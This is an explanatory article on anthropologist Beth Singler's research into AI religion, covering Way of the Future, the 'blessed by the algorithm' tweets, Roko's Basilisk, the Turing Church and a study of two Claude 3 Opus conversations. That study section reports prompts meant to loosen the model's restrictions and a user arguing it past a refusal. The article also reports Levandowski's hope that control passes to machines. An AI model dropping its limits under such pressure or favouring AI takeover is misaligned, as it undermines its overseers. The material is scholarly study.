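# Beth Singler on AI churches and the worship of artificial intelligence

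## What was Way of the Future, and who is Beth Singler?

Way of the Future is a church for the worship of artificial intelligence. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, set it up in California in 2015, dissolved it at the end of 2020 and announced its return in November 2023. Beth Singler is an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who studies how people respond to AI in religious terms, from those who treat it as a god to those who joke that an algorithm has blessed them. Levandowski's church is probably the best-known case in her field, though an unusual one, because for most of its existence it had a doctrine and funds but no documented congregation.

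Scholars of religion would call such a church a *new religious movement*, meaning a religious group of recent origin outside the long-established traditions. They use the term instead of "cult", which TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* noted in November 2017 is a label outsiders have often given such groups. Whether the church counted as a group is debatable, since it had a tax number but no members besides its founder. Brian Wilson, a historian of American religion, told TechNewsWorld that "new religions have started with less".

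### The church on paper

According to an essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School, Levandowski quietly filed the articles of incorporation in 2015, and the public learned the organisation's purpose only when Wired magazine broke the story in September 2017. The stated purpose was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping it. ("Godhead" is an old theological word for the divine nature.) The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, received a slightly different version, which Epstein quotes in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. It said the faith would focus on "the realization, acceptance, and worship" of this Godhead.

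At first, the church existed almost entirely on paper. Siviq, a website that republishes US nonprofit tax data, has its first return, for 2015. The return lists Levandowski as "Dean", unpaid, working five hours a week. Every sum on the form is zero, and the church reported no charitable activities. It filed the return on 31 October 2017, twenty-two months after the end of the year it covers and some weeks after Wired's first story.

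In mid-November Wired published an interview with Levandowski by its reporter Mark Harris. It was his first since Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's car project, sued Uber over trade secrets that he was accused of taking with him. Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* reported that the church planned to have a gospel called "The Manual", public worship ceremonies and probably a physical place of worship. Josh Crandall, a market analyst, suggested to TechNewsWorld that the whole thing might be a "diversionary tactic" in the lawsuit. Levandowski registered the church about two years before the case began, so the lawsuit can't explain its founding, but it could explain the timing of the publicity. Levandowski insisted that he was serious.

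### The argument for worship

Levandowski started from the prediction that AI would eventually, though "not next week or next year", become far smarter than humans. His church held that this was inevitable. Many technologists call the turning point the *singularity*, when AI is predicted to improve itself beyond human understanding or control. Levandowski preferred "Transition", which fits the rest of his argument because it emphasizes the transfer of power.

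Levandowski told Wired that what people are going to create "will effectively be a god". Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) quotes the line. He meant something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human", not a god who makes lightning or hurricanes. He asked what else anyone would call such a thing. This is more a proposal about how to use the word "god" than a claim about machines. On this usage, a god is anything far enough beyond humans in intelligence. Plenty of believers would reject that definition. Wilson told TechNewsWorld that something transcendental is the key to a new religious movement, and he wondered what kind of wisdom a machine would offer. Great intelligence would not obviously make a machine transcendental or wise.

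Levandowski said that something that much smarter than people would settle its own course, but that people could at least choose "how we act around it". Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* quotes the church's website, which said the church wanted control of the planet to pass from humans to machines in a "peaceful and respectful" way. Levandowski hoped that the machine would see people as its "beloved elders", look after them, and conclude that "Humans should still have rights, even though I'm in charge."

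He argued least for the last step, from good behaviour to worship. The website came close to a reason with the remark that it may be "important for machines to see who is friendly to their cause". Read plainly, this is an appeal to prudence, since a new ruler is coming and it would be wise to have a good record when it arrives. But the church also talked about AI as a parent might. In a passage that Graziosi (2021) quotes in *Alexander Levandowski*, it asked whether people wouldn't rather raise a "gifted child" to exceed their dreams, and teach it right from wrong, than lock it up because it might rebel. It added that machines should have rights, as animals do, once they show signs of intelligence.

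These two pictures conflict. Parents do not worship their children, and a parent who hopes to teach a child right from wrong still expects some influence over how the child turns out, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that decides its own course. The prudential picture also doesn't explain why such a machine would care who was friendly to it in 2017. One could answer that early treatment has a lasting effect on what an AI values, but then careful engineering and decent treatment would be what shaped those values, and worship would seem unnecessary.

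Levandowski's position also differs from *transhumanism*, the view that technology can and should improve humans, perhaps to the point of ending death. In his scheme, the machine rises while people settle into something like a comfortable retirement. Religious transhumanists also don't need a new church. According to ITPro's *Could you worship an AI god?*, Christopher Benek, a pastor and the founding chair of the Christian Transhumanist Association, thought that an AI god could be compatible with Christianity, as a technology that humans create under God's guidance. Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist who sees the singularity and the resurrection of the dead as the same thing.

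### Closure and relaunch

According to Siviq's tax figures, the church held $175,172 in 2019, took in one dollar and spent nothing. Even a small working congregation would normally record some collections or rent. Robitzki states in *Artificial Intelligence-Worshipping Church Officially Shuts Down* that the church never had a physical location, rituals or gatherings. Graziosi writes a little more cautiously that it had no location and "did not appear" to hold regular meetings or ceremonies. Both journalists drew on the same TechCrunch story, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but the tax figures are consistent with their accounts, and nobody appears to have published a description of a service.

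The church closed at the end of 2020, according to state and federal records reported by TechCrunch and relayed by Axios. Siviq's data also show zero assets for that year. Epstein writes that Levandowski formally closed it in February 2021, but that is when the news came out. In January 2021, Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski, who had pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from Google and had served none of his 18-month prison sentence.

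The money went to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a US civil-rights law organisation. Graziosi gives the sum as $175,172, exactly the church's assets in 2019. Siviq lists expenses of only $33,674 for 2020, which does not match a gift of that size. Epstein's "$172,000+" is a looser figure for the same donation. Levandowski told TechCrunch that the fund was doing "really important work in criminal justice reform", and both journalists connect the gift with the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. It is less clear why he closed the church, although he had not changed his mind about AI. Robitzki links the decision to a wish to do something with a more immediate effect, while Graziosi reports that Levandowski gave no explanation and had been considering it for some time.

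In November 2023 Levandowski announced on Bloomberg's *AI IRL* podcast that the church was back. Business Insider's *Former Google engineer and Trump pardonee Anthony Levandowski relaunches his AI church* (2023) quotes him as saying that "a couple thousand people" were already trying to build a "spiritual connection" with AI. That number is Levandowski's own. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeats it from the website ZeroHedge, and Epstein repeats it from Bloomberg, but neither offers a separate count. It is also unclear what these people were doing, and whether they were worshippers or just names on a mailing list.

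Levandowski's message had also changed. In 2017 he had described a future god, but now he spoke of things that people were "actually creating", which could "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and perhaps guide humanity. The first church was meant to prepare people for a handover. Now he asked how a person in rural America was supposed to relate to AI, and called Way of the Future a "mechanism" for such people to shape the public debate about how to build it. This sounds more like a civic forum than a church, and it fits poorly with his earlier view that the machine will decide for itself how it develops.

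The church's status in 2026 is unknown. No reporting from that year on its members, money or meetings seems to exist, but this does not prove that it has closed again, since a small online group could carry on for years without press coverage. The 2026 news about Levandowski concerns vehicles. *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski* (Popa, 2026) reports that Atoms, a new company from Uber founder Travis Kalanick, bought Levandowski's automation firm Pronto in March. Sources told the Financial Times that he now leads work on robotaxis at Atoms, but the company denies any plan to enter that market.

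### Singler's route to AI

Singler came to AI after studying religions that outsiders find hard to take seriously. She wrote her undergraduate thesis on modern pagan witchcraft as a case of "inventing religion". Her Cambridge doctorate, finished in 2016 and published as a book the next year, was on the Indigo Children, a New Age belief that certain children are born with special spiritual gifts. She has also written on Jediism, the religion that some people have drawn from the *Star Wars* films. In a 2014 article she discussed Jediism, the UK census and social media, and in a 2021 chapter she examined what happens to such a faith when a corporation buys the story and revises it. With this background, she is unlikely to dismiss a church because its founder is still alive or its god comes from science fiction.

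Singler began working on AI in February 2016, when she joined a project on human identity and "nearly human machines" at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge. She did ethnographic fieldwork, studying AI technologists and experts at first hand, and produced a series of short documentaries. She became a research fellow in AI at Homerton College, Cambridge, in 2018, and moved to Zurich as assistant professor in digital religion(s) in October 2022. In 2024 she published *Religion and Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction* and, with Fraser Watts, co-edited *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and AI*. She also co-supervises a doctoral student who works on new religious movements built around AI. Much of her own writing is about people who would never join a church like Levandowski's but who talk about AI in ways that resemble religion, a pattern scholars call implicit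 religion.

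## How does Singler tell an AI church from religious patterns in secular talk about AI?

The idea of implicit religion comes from Edward Bailey, an English clergyman and scholar who looked for things that work like religion in the lives of people who would not call them religious. His shortest definition of it was "commitment", which is very broad. Singler took up the idea as soon as she began to study AI, in a paper for a 2016 conference on implicit religion. Cruz (2025), in *Singler, Beth. Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that she also has a more specific idea in mind, that religion and AI affect each other in ways people adapt to without noticing or discussing them.

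Singler draws the distinction most clearly in *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), which examines how people deify AI, meaning that they speak of it or treat it as a god. Some, such as the founders of AI churches, do this in an "explicitly intentional" way, while others do it "implicitly through parody or metaphorical and evocative language". The difference lies in what people claim to be doing. Levandowski told the tax authorities that his organisation would worship an AI, so its religious purpose is explicit. Implicit religion takes more interpretation, and people differ in how aware they are of it. Someone who jokes about praying to YouTube knows the joke borrows from religion, while an atheist who expects a superintelligence to end death may sincerely see no resemblance to heaven.

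Groups that call themselves *un-religions* fall between the open churches and the secular talk. Singler described them in a podcast interview, transcribed in Singler and Cotter's *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (2020). They use words like "church" while distancing themselves from mainstream religion, often for practical reasons, and some openly want to use religion to draw people towards transhumanism. She granted that a sceptic could call such groups "not really, really religions", then asked, "But who gets to decide that?" Her question partly reflects an anthropologist's job, which is to describe what people do rather than judge whose religion is real. But if outsiders shouldn't overrule a group that says it is a church, it isn't obvious why they may overrule one that denies it.

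Singler places all of this on a spectrum and uses the word *entanglement* for what makes clean boundaries impossible. She takes it from Courtney Bender, who studied New Age believers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and argued that spiritual life there had thrived on its contact with science and secular institutions. In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler (2025) explain the term as a refusal to treat religion and AI as distinct from each other. Singler recalls in *AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods* (2023) that after a talk in Zurich, an older man told her he couldn't see what AI had to do with religion "when religion is just beliefs". She pointed out that no religion does without tools, buildings, clothes or written texts, but failed to convince him. She told the magazine Farsight that she found it impossible to consider religion and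 technology separately, though this "might be my bias". She may well be right about the history, but if all technology is entangled with religion, calling a particular case entangled doesn't show where it belongs on the spectrum.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

Singler's most detailed evidence of implicit religion comes from her study of the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", which she noticed during fieldwork on Twitter. People who wrote that they had been blessed usually meant that a platform had promoted their videos, found them good music or sent them work. She searched for the phrase and found 181 tweets, dated from 7 September 2014 to 9 October 2019, the day she collected them. She sorted them by hand into seven types. The table shows the 162 tweets that fit a single type. The other 19 fit two.

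| Type of tweet | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of the user's own content | 31 | "praying that tonight's upload gets blessed by the algorithm gods" |
| Quality of recommendations | 19 | A listener is pleased with the day's Spotify mixes |
| Luck in a gig-economy job | 33 | A driver has had a great day |
| Abstract | 54 | "Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm" |
| Specific religious elements | 15 | Computer monitors are "the new altars" |
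| Negative | 7 | "I have not been blessed by the algorithm today" |
| Science fiction references | 3 | A timeline of human submission ends with the computer villain of the film *I, Robot* |

Eleven of the mixed tweets also have specific religious elements, which brings the total with such elements to 26, or about one in seven. One of these users hailed the algorithm's "serene, all knowing majesty". Another liked the phrase because "It's like peace be with you in non religious tech speak", and Singler counted this tweet as religious even though the user called the phrase non-religious. Singler thinks the vagueness of the abstract tweets leaves room for a religious reading, but 32 of the 54 were replies to tweets about somebody's content or recommendations, so their readers probably knew what the blessing was.

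Use of the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" peaked in March 2018, when Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, posted that he had overheard a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft say, "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm". Coleman had an "eerie feeling" that this could become a common way to describe a day. Other users shared the tweet with comments, and the conversation continued at a lower level for months. Singler explains the phrase largely in economic terms. Software assigns the drivers their jobs by rules they cannot see, and both they and people who make videos for a living depend on such software for an uncertain income. People in that position can easily feel that something has chosen them. The tweets also include advice on winning the algorithm's favour through money, prayer, virtue or a deal with the devil. Singler found only seven tweets with "cursed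 by the algorithm" over the same period.

This is limited evidence of what the public believes. Singler calls the corpus small and writes that she is not trying to prove that the phrase is spreading. She searched one platform for one expression, and the famous driver is known only from a Twitter executive's report. She told Cotter that three of the 181 tweets were responses to things she had said in her own talks, so she was "muddling the field site a bit" herself. It is also hard to tell from a short tweet whether its author is joking. Marta Kołodziejska, one of four scholars who responded to the paper in a Brazilian journal in 2023, criticised it for treating both method and irony too briefly. Singler agreed that the account of method was a weakness, but said that sometimes there was no background to the tweets.

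She still concludes that the tweets count against the *secularisation thesis*, the claim that religion fades as societies become more modern and technological. They do challenge a strict version of it, which says that people who live with advanced technology stop finding religious ideas useful. But most versions concern belief, attendance and the authority of churches, and religious vocabulary can outlive all three. People say "goodbye", a contraction of "God be with you", whether or not they pray.

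Singler is also wary of the popular explanation that AI gods fill a "god-space" in people's minds. One of her objections is that this can bring back the secularisation thesis, since it suggests that religion has gone and left a gap. She also objects that it makes need the only source of religion, when people are also drawn by desire, culture, beauty and whatever spreads online. She was still using the phrase in 2023, when she wrote about how people fit the algorithm into the god-space, so she seems to object more to the theory of why people do this than to the image.

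### Roko's Basilisk

Roko's Basilisk is a harder case than the tweets. It is a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and the future of AI. It assumes that an all-powerful AI will exist one day and will want to have come into existence as early as possible. The AI would then have a reason to punish people who knew that it might come and did nothing to help, because the prospect of punishment would push people to help now. An obvious objection is that once the AI exists, punishment can no longer change the past. The argument avoids this objection only under unusual decision theories, in which an agent benefits from being the kind that carries out its threats.

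The threat works only on people who have heard of it, so reading the argument is supposed to put the reader at risk. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explains that the name comes from the basilisk of legend, a serpent that killed with a glance. The forum banned the topic. Singler (2016), in *Don't Read This Post*, quotes the notice that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

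Singler told the science blog The Last Word on Nothing that the Basilisk story was "an example of implicit religion", and that it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" adopt religious categories. In a later podcast supported by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, she called it "very clearly" a case of implicit religiosity. She compares it to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God because a believer gives up little, while someone who wrongly disbelieves could lose everything. The Basilisk has the same structure, with work on AI replacing faith and future torment replacing hell. The best-known objection to Pascal also applies to it. There could be another god who punishes the people who took the wager, just as there could be another AI that punishes those who helped to build its rival.

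Levandowski called his own project religious in a legal filing, whereas Singler is the one who describes the Basilisk and the Lyft driver's remark that way. The people who discuss superintelligence on LessWrong tend to have little patience for religion, and one of the users who answered Coleman was sure that the driver was joking. The cases also differ in what they require of people. The driver only had to keep driving, and Levandowski's filing called for the worship of a Godhead. Accepting the Basilisk would require much more, since anyone who accepted it might have to put every spare hour or dollar towards building the AI.

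The three cases also differ in whether they had a community, which puts them in a different order. Way of the Future had no documented congregation. LessWrong was a community with its own rules and vocabulary, but it did not form around the Basilisk, and it banned members from discussing the idea. Drivers swap theories online about how the software assigns rides, which is closer to a trade forum than a congregation. So the most openly religious of the three had very little religious life, while LessWrong, a secular forum, had a frightening doctrine, a taboo and people who took both seriously. Singler's spectrum mixes what people intend with how much their behaviour resembles religion. What people say about themselves is good evidence of the first but a poor guide to the second.

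Even so, her distinction is more careful than calling everything religion. Epstein describes both Way of the Future and Roko's Basilisk as "literal" examples of formal religious belief. That is fair to Levandowski, who described Way of the Future that way himself, but it fits badly with a forum that treated the Basilisk, the supposed doctrine, as a hazard to its readers.

### How a joke becomes respectable

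Cases can also move along the spectrum, and Singler uses Jediism as her model for this. In the UK censuses of 2001 and 2011, some people gave their religion as "Jedi" because they resented the question or disliked religion itself. She argues that such jokes can help a religion, because the more people talk about something, the more legitimate it seems. The sociologist Max Weber traced legitimacy to charisma, rationality and tradition, and scholars of new religions have mostly studied the charisma of founders. Singler suggests that online conversation can supply a kind of instant tradition, so that newcomers soon have a past to point to, even if much of it consists of jokes.

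She thinks that AI religions also rest on popular talk, parody and metaphor about AI gods. The evidence for this is weaker than for Jediism, which had a name, a census question and some people who wanted to be Jedi. In 2023 Singler knew of no AI religion that used the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". She suggested that open talk of AI gods might encourage people to use the phrase, but called this "merely conjecture". Ridicule also often succeeds in discrediting a religion. Lemasters (2024), in *Beth Singler, Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, summarises her account of how the public has treated new religions, first fearing them, then stereotyping them and finally mocking them. Whether mockery helps or hurts a new religion may depend on whether some people are ready to take the religion seriously.

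### Boss and Evolvi

Boss (2023), in *Reaching Through the Cloud*, admires Singler's work but doubts that the tweets show a religion forming. He tests them against Émile Durkheim, who thought that religion arises from *collective effervescence*, the shared excitement of a group that focuses on a sacred object and leaves its members feeling stronger. Boss finds nothing like this in the tweets. More views, a pleasant playlist or a good fare are welcome but don't produce such heightened excitement, and people receive them separately, often in competition with each other.

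Singler had also wondered whether the self-styled experts who explain algorithms on YouTube might be prophets or priests to their audiences. Boss thinks they are closer to Durkheim's magician, who "has a clientele, not a Church", because they sell techniques to customers who may never meet, rather than binding people into a community as a priest does.

Singler replied that religious and academic authorities have used the distinction between magic and religion to belittle other people's practices. She added that priests also ask their gods for favours, and that the experts' advice is often about attracting the algorithm's attention rather than controlling it, much as job applicants put keywords in a CV. These points about technique are reasonable, but they don't answer the observation that the people who write the tweets have no common life. Singler more or less concedes this when she writes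 that she found more obvious ritual and community in her fieldwork with intentional AI religions than in the tweets, though she maintains that both are "on the same spectrum".

In *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, Evolvi (2023) points out that Singler never defines religion. Evolvi counts this as a strength because it keeps attention on what people do and say. But she also asks how anyone can then identify something about AI as religious, and whether the tweets are the start of a new movement or old religious imagery that has survived. Singler answered the first question with a "theory of religious mind", in which scholars can assume that people have their own idea of what religion is and act accordingly, even if no single definition captures it. She answered the second with the "Why not both" internet meme, and then with her spectrum.

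This works well for Levandowski and for anyone who makes a knowing joke about algorithm gods, but badly for the cases where Singler most needs the word "implicit". The user who praised "non religious tech speak" had an idea of religion that excluded what he or she was doing. The same goes for a LessWrong member who thinks that religion is a mistake and the Basilisk is an argument. If Singler uses people's own ideas of religion to judge what is religious, she should accept those ideas even when they contradict her.

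### Can the term cover anything?

After a talk, a master's student asked Singler whether saying that a pair of jeans is "really blessing you" makes the jeans a god. Kołodziejska gave a similar example, of people who say that the "thrift gods" have blessed them with a bargain. Singler answered in 2023 that everyone knows what jeans are and what they do, whereas nobody clearly understands AI, which people imagine as a tool, a field of research, a future being and much else. Things that don't fit familiar categories attract religious language. She took the thrift gods more seriously because luck has a long history of religious interpretation, which suggests that her idea of what counts as religious is rather broad.

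Singler and Eiviler later gave another answer, that the blessing of algorithms matters far more than that of the thrift gods because algorithms help decide who gets a loan, how patients are treated and what happens on battlefields. They are right, but importance alone can't make something religious, since tax offices also change lives and few people worship them. Great power combined with hidden reasons is more promising, because it describes the position of both a gig worker and a farmer who prays for rain.

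The complaint that secular movements are too readily called religions is also familiar outside the study of AI. Quillette's *Secular Humanism is Not a Religion* (2019) objects that people now "dismiss anything you don't like by calling it" a religion. An essay from Heterodox Academy argues that the label "obscures more than it illuminates" when applied to "wokeness". Singler partly agrees. In a 2023 note, *New blog post on secular religion*, she objected to calling effective altruism and longtermism "secular religions". Effective altruism tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. Her objection is perhaps compatible with keeping the term "implicit religion", which can apply to a single story or expectation within a movement, whereas "secular religion" is a verdict on the whole movement. According to Cruz, Singler's book also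 lists the habit of calling movements religious when their members may not see themselves that way as a problem for scholars.

Some of those members have argued back in detail. In 2002 Mitchell Howe, a writer in futurist circles, considered the "Sysop", a hypothetical AI that would run the world much as a system operator runs a computer. Singler quotes his remark that "It would take a pretty unusual concept of God" to make the comparison work, because a Sysop would not expect worship, could not take credit for creating the universe and would obey mortals. These are good reasons not to call the Sysop a god. But Singler claims that the hopes people place in it resemble religious hopes, which is much harder to refute, and Howe's reasons leave that question open.

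That difficulty is the main weakness of implicit religion as a concept. An essay on the AI and Faith website applies a stricter test. According to the essay, transhumanism as a whole lacks features that often mark new religious movements, such as separation from outsiders and a central charismatic leader, though smaller groups such as the Turing Church may qualify. Singler offers no comparable list for implicit religion, so it is hard to say when a secular community would not count as implicitly religious. A contributor to Critical Religion would go further and abandon the general concept of religion as a tool of analysis.

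A more modest remedy is to ask what the word "religious" adds in each case. It is useful for the Basilisk, because the parallel with Pascal's wager points to a known flaw in the argument and helps explain why a few paragraphs on a forum could frighten people who thought talk of hell couldn't scare them. It adds much less in the case of the Lyft driver, who had a good day on a system that the driver depended on for a living and whose rules the company did not disclose.

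## What does Singler say about Way of the Future, other AI churches and chatbot gods?

Singler has written far more about people like the Lyft driver than about Levandowski. Her fullest direct comment on Way of the Future is only a few sentences in an interview, Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, which her website announced in March 2026. She summed up the argument Levandowski made in his 2017 Wired interview as the claim that if an AI does everything a god can do, it is essentially a god. She called this "a weird reworking of the Turing test but for divinity".

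A machine passes the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if people can't tell its answers in conversation from a human's, whatever is going on inside it. The comparison is a good one because Levandowski also cared about performance and showed little interest in what a god is made of. But Singler's version is more demanding than Levandowski's. He asked only for enormous intelligence, whereas most believers also expect a god to do things like create the world or forgive sins. Her version also lacks the Turing test's human for comparison, since there is no agreed example of a god.

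Singler told Farsight that a religious believer would find the whole idea "ridiculous", because people can't simply devise a god, and that this is why believers end up talking about AI "pseudo religions or cults". She describes her own position as methodologically agnostic, meaning that she leaves open whether any god is real and studies what people do. She pointed out that someone who thinks humans invented every god could see Levandowski as continuing a very old habit. Singler and Eiviler describe a similar exchange in 2024 at Greenbelt, a Christian festival in the UK, where someone asked Singler whether AI would lead to "fake religions" and she questioned the word "fake".

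This neutrality is reasonable for an anthropologist, but it doesn't help explain the oddest fact about Way of the Future, its lack of any known congregation. A scholar can be agnostic about the god and still ask who, if anyone, attended the church.

Her other references to Way of the Future are even shorter. *Blessed by the algorithm* has a section on AI new religious movements, her term for new religions centred on AI, but it never names the church. The nearest Singler comes is a VentureBeat headline from October 2017 about an AI god that would "write its own bible". The 2025 chapter with Eiviler names the church in a footnote, alongside Theta Noir and a group called New Order Technoism. The three groups illustrate one of the answers that people have given online to the question "Will AI create a religion?", which is that AI will inspire religious belief in humans. Singler therefore classes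 Way of the Future as a religion that people make about AI, rather than one that an AI might make for itself.

The reading list for *The Church that wants to build God* (Kalman, 2025), a podcast episode with Singler, names the Turing Church and Theta Noir rather than Levandowski's Way of the Future, although the episode's title sounds like a description of his project. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article for the University of Zurich about Singler's research, Ritter writes that Way of the Future "has since disbanded". The remark is Ritter's, not a quotation from Singler, and the article doesn't mention the relaunch that Levandowski announced in 2023. It is therefore not evidence that Singler thinks the church has gone, or that the church closed a second time.

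### The Turing Church

Singler writes much more about the Turing Church, a transhumanist movement that grew out of several online communities and has links to an earlier group, the Order of Cosmic Engineers. Giulio Prisco, one of the church's founders, set out its ideas in *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018). He calls the book a "loose collection of ideas, visions, and tales", and Singler treats it as the closest thing the church has to a doctrinal document.

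Prisco expects people to travel to the stars and find gods there, which Singler takes to mean alien intelligences. He also expects them to build gods, in the form of AI, to become gods themselves, and eventually to have the technology to resurrect the dead. Leading members call this creating "theism from deism". As Singler explains it, they think that if gods ever existed, they are not in evidence now, but that technology could change this. Prisco also talks about "time magic", in the sense of Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.

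The book has two models of God. The "Natural God" emerges from intelligent life inside the universe and gradually gains complete mastery of space and time. The "Sysop God" runs our universe from outside, as a computer simulation. Singler traces the word "Sysop" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and suggests that, if Mitchell Howe's account of the Sysop is right, praise would not move the god behind a simulated universe. But Howe was describing an AI that people might build. Prisco's Sysop God computes the universe and everyone in it, and so has a strong claim to be its creator. Most of Howe's objections don't apply to it.

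The Turing Church also differs from Way of the Future in what it promises. Levandowski expected a machine to take charge and hoped it would be kind. Prisco wants our descendants to join the "God-like beings among the stars" and remake the universe, and he sees AI as only one way to get there. Both groups fit Singler's label, but only Way of the Future was set up to worship an AI.

In 2018 Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, argued that Prisco and other transhumanists want humanity to reach perfection through "its own suicide", because posthumans would take its place. Singler replies that Prisco would not describe his aims that way. Singler is surely right about how he sees them, but Tirosh-Samuelson's charge is about what his plan would do. Whether turning into a god counts as surviving or dying depends on how much of a person has to stay the same. Prisco also promises to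 bring back the dead, so he needs an answer to that question anyway.

### Why call it a church?

Prisco is open about finding religion useful. One of the church's stated purposes is to "hack religion", and he suggests that transhumanists could use existing religions as "viral vectors" for new spiritual ideas based on science, instead of inventing new religions. (In gene therapy, a viral vector is a virus altered to carry new genes into a patient's cells.) He thinks the Enlightenment's scientific worldview left many people without a sense of purpose. He also complains about transhumanists' "knee-jerk reactions" to anything that sounds like religion.

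Prisco's book illustrates the "quite pragmatic" use of the word "church" to draw people towards transhumanism, which came up in Singler and Cotter's interview. Singler later told Farsight that some newer groups want to use the "technology" of religion to bring people into speculative discussions. She thinks it natural for people who are stuck for ideas to look for what already works. A church has advantages over a futurist mailing list because people know roughly what to do in a church and expect to hear about death there.

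A practical motive doesn't make a group insincere. Singler mentions that some American evangelicals first opposed the cinema and later built their own film industry, which doesn't mean they stopped believing. Prisco, too, appears to mean what he writes about resurrection. The viral vector metaphor is less reassuring, since a vector works by getting past a cell's defences. But he doesn't always need to introduce his ideas covertly. He is involved with the Mormon Transhumanist Association, and Mormonism already includes the idea that humans can become gods.

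Theta Noir is harder to classify because it looks like something between an art project and a religion. It appears with the Turing Church in the chapter on new religions in Singler's 2024 book, which Lemasters quotes as covering "both intentional and playful efforts to develop AI religions". The review of the book for AI and Faith quotes the group's goal of celebrating a future "superorganism born of code, destined to recreate us". In a news report reposted by Ingram, a Theta Noir representative named Johnson hoped to work with artists on a space where people could meet AI and "feel the magick". Aleister Crowley, the English occultist, used that spelling to distinguish ritual magic from stage tricks. Because the group is deliberately playful, it also falls on both sides of Singler's contrast between intentional deification and parody.

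Singler has said very little about the Church of Assimilation. She told Cotter that it had "recently got in touch" with her and that she had looked into what it was doing. She said she knew about "assimilation theory" but did not explain it or describe any members or rituals. She cited the group as one of several that define their spirituality partly in relation to AI. The group may have contacted her because attention from a Cambridge academic can make a small religion look more established, or it may simply have wanted to talk.

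### Two conversations with Claude

Levandowski's first church and Prisco's both look forward to gods that don't exist yet. More recently, Singler has studied people who believe they have already met one in a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce language. Her first detailed study of such exchanges was *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), written with Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. It examined two conversations that Shanahan had in March 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

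The first conversation, mostly about consciousness, ran to 43,000 words over 49 turns. The second, about the end of the world and related spiritual themes, ran to 14,000 words over 38 turns. Shanahan began both with prompts meant to loosen the model's usual restrictions. In the second, he used a developers' interface that let him edit the model's replies, though he supplied only seven words to finish incomplete answers and inserted one imaginary file.

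Singler brought the methods she had used with New Age believers and transhumanists. An ethnographer "brackets off" whether people's claims are true and asks where their ideas come from and who else shares them. The two authors did the same with Claude's claims about itself. They sorted the first conversation under 29 themes and the vocabulary of the second into five types, ranging from explicitly religious terms to references to popular culture.

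Shanahan and Singler found that Claude drew on a very large body of existing religious material. Their table of sources has ten entries, including Judaism, Hinduism, Gnosticism and the New Age movement. Claude mixed this material with ideas from writers on the singularity and with the "Omega Point" of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who imagined all minds eventually uniting. Teilhard's vision centred on Christ, whom transhumanist accounts often leave out. Shanahan and Singler judged that much of the text was quotation or remix of a kind people had circulated for decades.

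The conversations contained no specifically Islamic terms. Singler later told Farsight that some Muslims want more Arabic texts digitised so that language models do not leave out Islamic perspectives. The missing terms could be a small example of that problem, or they may only reflect what Shanahan asked for, since he brought up Buddhism and goddesses himself.

The authors also noticed that Claude got some sacred phrases wrong, dropping the accents from a Buddhist mantra and garbling a chant from Crowley's Gnostic Mass. They suggest this may reflect a system choosing likely words one at a time without fully understanding them. The mistakes are weak evidence for that, because English-speaking Buddhists often leave out the accents too, and people frequently misquote their own scriptures.

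The paper is more convincing about Shanahan's part in producing the religion. He asked Claude to take the form of Maitreya, the future Buddha, and it soon called itself "the Maitreya-Claude, bodhisattva of the digital aeon". Claude repeatedly called its godlike state "mindfire", a word from his opening prompts. It whispered back when he wrote that he was whispering, but not otherwise. He introduced every imaginary object in the two conversations, including a cup of tea. He also kept urging Claude on, at one point writing "Do not be afraid. Go there." When Claude refused to continue with a scene of madness and annihilation because it might glorify self-destruction, he argued until it agreed.

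Shanahan and Singler acknowledge that an ethnographer tries not to lead people towards particular answers, whereas many of Shanahan's prompts were designed to coax them out. An ethnographer who questioned a believer this way would have a hard time publishing the result. Shanahan and Singler also note that it would take a systematic study to establish exactly how the prompts shaped the conversations. The paper shows that a determined user could get an elaborate religious performance out of a 2024 model, but it has no ordinary conversations for comparison, so it can't show how often this happened to people who weren't trying. Claude 3 Opus also carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Shanahan and Singler warned that this would change as newer systems kept records of earlier chats, so a user's influence could build up over time.

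Shanahan had taken his opening prompts from people who share such experiments online. According to Singler and Eiviler, many of these people see themselves as steering AI towards benevolence, and some are interested in *hyperstition*, the philosopher Nick Land's word for an idea that helps to make itself real. They talk to the AI they hope for as though it already existed, to bring it about. This could work through training. Companies can use conversations to train later models, as Shanahan and Singler point out, and transcripts posted online may end up in training data too. Enough stories about a kind machine might make later models slightly more likely to behave like one, though the effect may be small, since a few hundred transcripts would be a tiny share of what a model learns from.

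### Leilan and petertodd

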